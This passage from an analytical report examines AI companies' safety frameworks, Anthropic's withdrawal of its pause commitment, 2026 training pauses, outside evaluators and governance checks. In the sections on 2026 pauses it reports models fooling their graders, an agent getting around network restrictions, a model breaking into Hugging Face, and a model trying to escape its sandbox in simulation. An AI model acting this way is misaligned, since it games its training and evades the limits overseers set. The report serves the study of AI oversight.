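This is consistent. A business owner may be right to declare bankruptcy, and banks will still be warier of lending to her.

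Other critics thought the decision itself was wrong. One argued that "cautious" describes how a developer behaves, so a cautious company that speeds up to match a reckless one is no longer cautious. This is a good objection to the idea that the world is safer whenever Anthropic stays in front, because staying in front only helps if the company acts differently once it is there. Mowshowitz has a related worry that Anthropic will invest less in precautions now that it doesn't have to pause if they are missing.

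### Who had relied on the promise?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, asked Anthropic's staff about this. He claimed that the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider stricter ones. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also helped attract investors, but couldn't confirm it.

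Thomas thought it likely that critics had sometimes been dismissed. He said the policy had played some role in recruitment, but talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered significantly more. He declined to discuss fundraising.

Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making important plans because of the pause commitment, and he couldn't recall encountering one himself. He has a point, since most of the complaints describe an impression rather than a decision. But the employees most likely to have relied on the commitment now own shares in a very valuable company and have little reason to complain in public. Critics who went easier on Anthropic because of the policy may not be able to say when they did. The shortage of named cases is therefore only weak evidence that few people relied on the commitment.

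People who joined Anthropic in 2025 may have the best complaint. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach that February, and Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something similar in January. On March 31, Anthropic published version 2.1, in which it still called the policy a public commitment. The change was still only a proposal, and Mowshowitz has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently" before their release. But Anthropic could have said that it was reconsidering the commitment, and someone choosing between two jobs that summer would have wanted to know.

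Other companies relied on Anthropic in a looser sense. Many modelled their frameworks on its policy, according to Williams and Freund, but they could do that without believing that Anthropic would follow it. Relying on the pause commitment itself would have meant slowing down because they expected Anthropic to do the same, and no competitor is known to have done that.

Legislators are the most important case and the hardest to judge. In 2023, people worried about AI disagreed about whether to press governments for direct limits on AI development, such as caps on computing power, or to develop tests and conditional commitments first. Habryka, who favoured direct limits, estimates that around 60 percent of the field's talent and funding moved into the conditional approach. Others in the discussion thought he overstated this. If he is roughly right, the promise affected what experts told governments,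 even if no legislator read it.

Thomas replies that the aim was to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules worked at a company. Karnofsky says he saw almost no appetite for laws that would slow AI down immediately, so he doubts that much was lost. Neither side can show what governments would have done without Anthropic's promise, and nobody in the exchange named a bill that failed because of it.

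### Williams and Freund change their minds

Williams and Freund assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic says the risk is unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead.

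They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They valued the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, and thought the Roadmap made it easier to judge Anthropic's progress. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so in their view the company was giving up less than it seemed to be.

Their main argument compares three options:

- Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when it had to, which would have meant falling behind its competitors.
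- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding very little risk, even if that was untrue.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

Williams and Freund prefer the last because they think it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

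They still have several worries. Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding, and some people now trust the company less. Other companies might weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They think that if Anthropic's real problem is that no company can act alone, it should be campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic also still largely evaluates its own compliance.

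They also name some commitments that Anthropic could have made without falling behind its competitors, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level. This weakens the comparison of three options, because Anthropic could have dropped the pause commitment and accepted firmer limits elsewhere. It could also have said plainly that it was breaking a promise.

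### What happens to the next promise?

If a company is certain to break a promise, it should say so early. People can then stop relying on the promise, and legislators will know they need another way to get the same protection. Karnofsky makes a similar point when he agrees with the message to regulators that they can't leave this to the companies.

Anthropic could choose whether to keep its promise. If a company earns credit for honestly announcing that it won't do something difficult, it can easily get out of any difficult promise. Outsiders also have to decide what they can infer about the company from the announcement.

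Suppose observers think a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. When a promise becomes inconvenient, a reliable developer keeps it 78 percent of the time, openly withdraws it 20 percent of the time because it was a mistake, and quietly breaks it 2 percent of the time. For an unreliable developer, the figures are 2, 60 and 38 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern seems realistic.

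| What observers see | Chance that the developer is reliable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| It keeps the promise | about 98% |
| It openly withdraws the promise | 25% |
| It quietly breaks the promise | 5% |
| It openly withdraws a second promise | 10% |

The calculation gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a reliable developer and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for an unreliable one, and 0.1 is 25 percent of the 0.4 total. Openness preserves much more trust than a quiet breach would, but the developer still loses half of the trust it started with.

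The last row matters because many people think that Anthropic has done this before. Ruben Bloom, who has worked on LessWrong with Habryka, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When Anthropic abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became the reason to worry less. Mowshowitz also had the impression that Anthropic had committed to staying behind the frontier, though he allows that it may never strictly have promised to. Someone who counts that episode as a broken promise will trust the company much less now than someone who doesn't. Williams and Freund had less trust to lose, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

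Lost trust affects some promises more than others. Anthropic can publish a Risk Report every few months without giving up much, so outsiders can expect it to do so even if they think it drops promises that come to require large sacrifices. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November 2026 requires more, but far less than an open-ended pause would. People will now find it hard to believe promises that require large sacrifices, and those are the ones that competitors and governments would most need to rely on.

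Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits rather than assume that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger was the enforcement mechanism. Both concerns are reasonable. Companies will learn to keep quiet if critics punish an open withdrawal as severely as a secret breach. But if critics forgive it completely, a company loses nothing by withdrawing its next promise as soon as it becomes a burden.

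## Have developers held back when it was costly?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and in August it announced that it had paused some of its training. OpenAI had promised much less about pausing, yet it paused training of its most capable models twice that year. So developers sometimes hold back when no commitment requires it. Advocates of flexible frameworks still have to show that this happens when it is costly, and advocates of firm commitments have to show that written duties change what companies do.

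### Did the ASL-3 deadline bring safeguards forward?

Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 safeguards to be ready for the first model that might need them, rather than by a calendar date. Anthropic had them ready for Claude Opus 4, but it might have built them at about the same time without a policy.

Anthropic had strong reason to add the filter even without its policy. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI put comparable safeguards on ChatGPT agent two months later, but it also had a written threshold, so this doesn't show what a company without one would have done.

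Karnofsky's account of the work inside Anthropic is more useful because it shows effort rising and falling with the requirement. Staff worked urgently toward ASL-3 and lost that urgency once ASL-4 security looked out of reach. If worry about misuse had been enough to drive the work, the urgency should have lasted. The deadline probably led Anthropic to build the safeguards sooner, though his account doesn't show that it would never have built them otherwise.

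The same release would also have required Anthropic to define ASL-4 first, but the company had just withdrawn that promise. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those thresholds, which the current policy still lacked.

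Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards but dropped its commitment to define ASL-4. The immediate expense can't explain this, because writing a definition costs far less than building safeguards. But a precise definition would have committed the company to much more expensive safeguards later. Anthropic also made the change hard to spot. Obsolete found that the main version history did not mention it, although a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page did.

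### Pledges without penalties

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and transparency. Nine more had joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving points only for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

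Outsiders had almost no way to tell whether most of these companies were keeping this promise. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and preferred not to describe how.

The twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge in 2024 agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all, in the extreme case, if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By late 2025, at least six of them had not published the framework they promised, though publishing a document is about the easiest thing a company can promise. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Those scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its score.

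Chemical companies had tried something similar decades earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association later set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. Members reported on their own progress, and no outsider inspected them. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had no record of doing so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

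King and Lenox could measure chemical companies' conduct independently of the Responsible Care programme, because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year. Nobody studying AI companies has a comparable measure. They took the reports for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high emissions had also been more likely to join.

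The programme may still have had an effect. If it raised expectations across the whole industry, companies outside it may have cleaned up too, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss that. But King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure can make companies honour a shared code when nobody punishes them for ignoring it, and they found no sign that it did.

Anthropic relies partly on the same kind of pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice partly to show that they would fit in. Even so, good AI researchers are scarce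 and can change jobs easily, so this pressure is probably stronger than any on makers of bulk chemicals, though it can only work on practices that recruits can see.

### Restraint that no commitment required

Anthropic decided not to release the first Claude in 2022, when it had about 50 employees and did not yet have a safety framework. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars, and quotes Amodei as suspecting that it was right but "not totally clear-cut".

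The table lists the main cases from 2026. Each developer decided by itself when to start and had the power to stop.

| What the developer did | Trigger | Length | Stated cost | Did its framework require this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Claude Mythos | Danger of public release | February to June | "A significant chunk" of its lead | No known duty |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were outrunning its checks | About a month, from April | No figure | No |
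| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face break-in; early evidence about Astra | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work | Arguably for Astra, otherwise no |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Unauthorised actions by models in outside tests | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | No figure | No |
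| OpenAI paused most training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around network restrictions, by one account | Perhaps a month | No figure | Arguably for internal use |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | October release abandoned | No figure | Arguably |
| Anthropic kept some newer models from general release | Misuse safeguards not good enough | Open-ended in November | "Costly delays" | Unclear |
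| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | No incident; security and alignment work | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Substantial" | No |
| Anthropic stopped using new models for capability research at first | Risk of AI improving itself | 14 days for each model | No figure | No |

**OpenAI in August.** OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then examined each kind of work before letting it restart. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay. OpenAI said that the large training run it restarted on August 28 was for future versions of Astra, and that some smaller experimental runs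 were still on hold in September.

Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first said that the model might have Critical abilities. The pause may have delayed the release a little, but the longer hold applied to models that customers would not have seen for some time.

**OpenAI in September.** The second pause was broader. Press Trust of India traces it to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents involving government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. By October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming, so at least part of the pause probably lasted about a month.

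On September 28, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's framework required sufficient safeguards before the company deployed a model this capable, so OpenAI could have reached the same decision by applying its own rules. This case looks most like what a safety framework is supposed to do, because the company held back a product close to release after a bad test result.

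**Anthropic before the summer incidents.** According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public. The four-month delay was the longest of the year, and it began in the month that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

Anthropic also slowed its own training that spring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its graders. By April, staff were creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than they could check them, so Anthropic froze all changes for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the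 environments in use and returned those to use only after fixing them.

At about the same time, the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Unlike most of the other pauses, this one had end conditions that the company wrote down in advance.

Anthropic has some evidence that the freeze was useful. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with known flaws, and in simulations that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. But these were only simulations, and Anthropic concedes that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. It suspects the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer.

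In August, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also stopped training in the riskier environments for several weeks, but had restarted most of this training by the end of the month.

Anthropic's November delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, differed in that, according to Amodei, no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic continued smaller research projects and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

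Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until the classifiers against misuse improved. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement.

The 14-day wait starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, staff may not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work. The aim is to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Researchers would presumably spend some of that time testing a new model anyway, so the trial may slow the company down by much less than 14 days.

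### How much did the pauses cost?

Neither company has said how much holding back cost in dollars. For OpenAI, the pause may have cost less than the extra monitoring. The pause lasted two weeks, about 4 percent of a year, while the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers for as long as OpenAI keeps it running.

Anthropic's six-week training delay was a larger sacrifice than it sounds. Amodei argues in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six weeks of progress would have taken about 12 weeks a year earlier (range 8 to 18). The actual loss was smaller because other research continued during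 the delay.

Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for slowing down. The company had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. The rise is a poor measure of what the delay cost, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the essay contained other news.

The newsletter Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether the delay happened, because no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But it also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on October 26, and listed slower progress than its competitors among the risks to investors. Because a false statement there would be legally risky, Anthropic probably did postpone something, though the prospectus doesn't show that training would otherwise have started in November.

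Many of the pauses also came when developers had unusually little temptation to proceed. After an embarrassing accident, a company that carries on as before may lose customers and invite regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the government to help build a way to slow AI development. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Each company could also see its main rival slowing down, so it was less likely to fall behind.

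Holding back Mythos was probably a harder decision, since no scandal had prompted it and Anthropic risked losing its lead. No particular incident prompted the pretraining delay either.

### What would a firmer rule have changed?

People who favour flexibility can point out that nobody in 2023 wrote a rule about faulty training environments. Most of the pauses in 2026 were a response to the danger that models would do damage during tests or learn bad habits in training. Staff who noticed these problems could act on them without first showing that a model had crossed a threshold. This supports Karnofsky's view that rules written early tend to focus on the wrong things.

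But discretion also let OpenAI leave the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored until after the damage was done. A rule requiring monitoring in every test with tools would have helped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

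A firmer rule would have made the biggest difference to how the pauses ended. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its AI research threshold, its old policy would have required a pause that could easily have lasted much longer than six weeks. Under its current policy, Anthropic can restart as soon as it is satisfied, and it hasn't published a standard that its security must meet by January.

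Anthropic might instead have rewritten the old rule that week and gone ahead. Nobody can know which would have happened. OpenAI did have a written duty to halt development at the Critical level, and it began releasing Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached that level. This is only one case, and the rule was badly specified, but it gives no reason to assume that a written requirement to halt would have produced a long halt.

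Anthropic could turn some of its voluntary measures into firmer duties, and Amodei says the company hopes to "formalize" them over time. Until it does, it can end the 14-day experiment without amending its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Roadmap goals and outside evaluators

Anthropic has also made softer pledges that require work or openness rather than delay. The company says its Frontier Safety Roadmap has gone well so far, and it met the goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early. But none of the goals it has met required it to withhold a product.

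In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Doing this means giving up some secrecy and accepting some embarrassment, so it is harder than publishing a Roadmap but much easier than stopping work.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit would, though it may still do honest work.

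In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Under the terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR was then the only evaluator with this much access, and groups at the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still needed permission to publish.

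From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how fast Anthropic was progressing, and it published the results on November 5. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The conclusion was still important, and Anthropic let METR publish it two weeks before the company's shares began trading. Five days after the report, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic would probably have considered it anyway.

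OpenAI has delivered less of what Altman promised. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
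- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz considers these good choices and useful projects, but nothing like employee-level access. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which staff they may talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why they were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised in public.

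OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. It may give the assessors more access later, since it calls this the first phase. But the pledge required no pause and no lost sales, and within about nine weeks of making it the company was offering a narrower version.

Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. METR is better placed to check this at Anthropic, where its agreement lets it report on the company's practices. Amodei's essay raises the possibility of an evaluator judging which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait, but according to Tech Trenches, the essay doesn't say anyone will check whether staff are observing the wait.

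## What would make a framework harder to weaken?

Anthropic could add its 14-day wait to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this would help only if the policy itself were hard to weaken. Several measures could make a developer lose more when it weakens a published commitment. They range from requiring the company to explain itself to taking the decision away from the company, which can also make mistakes harder to correct.

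### Explaining every change

Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. This makes it riskier to weaken the policy quietly, but a developer willing to explain its changes can still change anything.

The changelog is also incomplete. Anthropic gives twelve paragraphs to the October 2024 revision but two sentences to version 3.0, one of which refers readers to a blog post. Someone reading only the log would not learn that the company had dropped its pause commitment. The log does now mention that Anthropic withdrew its promise to define safety levels in advance, a change Obsolete could not find in the main version history in 2025.

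A marked-up copy showing every deleted word is harder to slant than a summary, and software can make one in seconds. But it helps little with a complete rewrite, because nearly every line has changed. For version 3.0, a list of the old duties showing whether Anthropic had kept, changed or dropped each one would have helped readers more.

Anthropic's duty to explain now covers its conduct as well as its policy. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It must also discuss any Roadmap goals that it changed or failed to meet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a similar pledge in the October Roadmap. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it hasn't.

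Such duties take some staff time but block almost no useful changes, so they are worth having. However, they do little to deter a company from making a revision it is prepared to defend.

### Who has to agree inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which take effect only if the board approves them. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the decision stands unless the board reverses it.

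Anthropic's procedure is better because it requires the board to approve changes. Without that requirement, a busy board can let a bad change through by doing nothing. Even so, under these rules the board must have approved all eight revisions of Anthropic's policy. It may have discouraged others that never became public. But directors hear about a proposed change mainly from the executives who want it, and the company the directors are responsible for may lose money if they refuse.

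Staff can act as a second check. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and they must be able to report to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can take complaints about that officer to a board member. The company must investigate every report, protect the person who made it from retaliation, and update the board each quarter. It must promptly tell the board, but not the public, about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

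These channels should make it harder to ignore the policy. They do much less to stop the company from weakening it, because an employee can't report a breach of a rule that the board has already removed. Anthropic's roughly annual outside review has the same limit. It covers the main procedural commitments in the policy and "not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic could let staff use the same channels to object to a proposed amendment, with their objections going directly to the board instead of through management. This would hardly delay a sensible change, and directors would learn whether the people who run the tests agree that a rule is unworkable.

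### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the trust has been able to require an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards.

The trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, so the trust can't stop the board from deleting the clause that requires its approval.

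The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It holds a single share that has no financial value and can't be sold, and its five trustees vote that share together to elect a majority of the directors. But the trust's control over that majority is limited, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

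If the board decides by simple majority, loosening the framework takes four of the seven votes. The trust's three directors could block it only if another director voted with them. They might also support it, since nothing obliges them to vote as the trustees would.

The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a new company, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the board's own safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former official in the Trump White House.

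This structure protects the policy well against outside investors, who can't outvote the founders or easily replace the board, but much less against the founders themselves. Before Anthropic had public shareholders, its management proposed dropping the pause commitment.

Anthropic could strengthen this check by requiring the trust's consent whenever the company loosens the policy. The trustees would need expert staff to judge technical amendments, and decisions might take longer. But the trustees already have to judge arguments about marginal risk, which are at least as difficult.

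### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

Neither company's amendment procedure distinguishes between making a framework stricter and making it weaker. A developer could instead let management tighten the rules immediately, but require public notice, written reasons and outside consent before loosening them.

A notice requirement would most affect revisions made shortly before a release. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic published a footnote that excluded more insiders from its security standard. If it had needed to give 60 days' notice, the change would have taken effect on July 13, 52 days after it released Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the old wording, postpone the model, or release it in open breach. If Anthropic was right that insiders added little to the risk, the delay would have added very little safety.

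The company could easily have followed the same rule for version 3.0 and given 60 days' notice, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the new approach for about a year. Outsiders could then have objected before the board voted.

Outside consent is a stronger check, but the outsider may be too cautious. A reviewer who approves a change that leads to an accident will get the blame, while few people will notice if refusing a change makes staff waste hours on a pointless test. So outside consent should probably be required only for changes to provisions that can delay a model or require safeguards, and staff should be free to replace a poor test with a better one. Somebody would still have to check that the new test wasn't simply easier to pass.

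A developer would also have an incentive to describe a loosening as something else. Anthropic made about twenty main changes to its policy between October 2024 and July 2026. Nine clearly loosened it, but four were hard to classify. For example, the May 2026 threshold for novel weapons covered less destructive weapons but excluded models that only assist a team of experts. Anthropic could honestly have described this as a tightening to a critic who honestly saw it as a loosening. The outsider should therefore classify the change, and treat doubtful cases as loosening.

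Karnofsky's remarks about the 2023 policy suggest that a one-way rule might also make developers reluctant to tighten anything. One remedy is to let developers adopt a new duty for a fixed trial period, after which it lapses unless they renew it. Anthropic could add its 14-day wait to the policy for a one-year trial. To stop developers from labelling every duty a trial, the one-way rule could exempt only trial duties that go beyond the existing framework.

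The procedure itself also has to be hard to change, or management could repeal the one-way rule and then loosen the framework. A developer could put the rule in its corporate charter, which normally takes a shareholder vote to change, although at Anthropic the founders control most of the votes. It could also agree by contract with an outside body to pay a large sum if it loosened the framework without that body's consent. However, American courts may refuse to enforce a payment that looks like a punishment rather than compensation for a loss.

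### Pledges among competitors

None of this answers Anthropic's objection that a lone pause may achieve nothing. A developer can meet that objection with a pledge that takes effect only once named competitors have signed it too, so none of them would be acting alone.

Anthropic's promises about competitors are not pledges of this kind, because competitors have nothing to sign and Anthropic alone decides when the promises apply and whether to amend them. A firmer version would name the companies, set a start date, let an outsider check compliance, and penalize leaving. Developers would also need legal advice, because competition authorities may treat an agreement among rivals to hold back products as a cartel. Government support would reduce that risk.

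On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his commitment on embedded evaluators. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would owe the other signatories nothing, but it might anger the administration, which can matter a good deal to a business that wants government contracts.

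A joint text can also give a company a reason to do less than it promised separately, as when OpenAI cited the accord instead of Sam Altman's broader pledge on outside evaluators.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would be easier to compare across companies. He wants developers to measure their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures as log-perplexities, where a lower number means better prediction. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they translate roughly as follows:

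| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next piece of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

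A numerical limit would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "significantly help", and harder to move without anyone noticing. But Pachocki acknowledges serious weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers train and test on different data, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without its perplexity falling. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. OpenAI took its figures from its internal code, so a competitor couldn't reproduce them without access to it.

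Publishing the figures was still a real concession, since Pachocki admits that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the limits. Someone would also have to decide when the monitoring milestone has been met, and OpenAI would have a large commercial interest in a lenient decision.

### Laws that hold developers to their own words

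California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 regulates how a developer announces a change to its framework but lets the developer decide what to change. A company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day, and explain the change almost a month later. The law therefore doesn't block useful revisions, but it also blocks few harmful ones.

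The duty to comply is stronger because a developer that breaks its own published rule also breaks the law. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel.

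The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. A developer tempted to release a model early would worry much more about the lawsuit itself, which could expose internal documents and alarm customers.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much a framework's wording matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied the violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for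 models that could also act independently over long periods.

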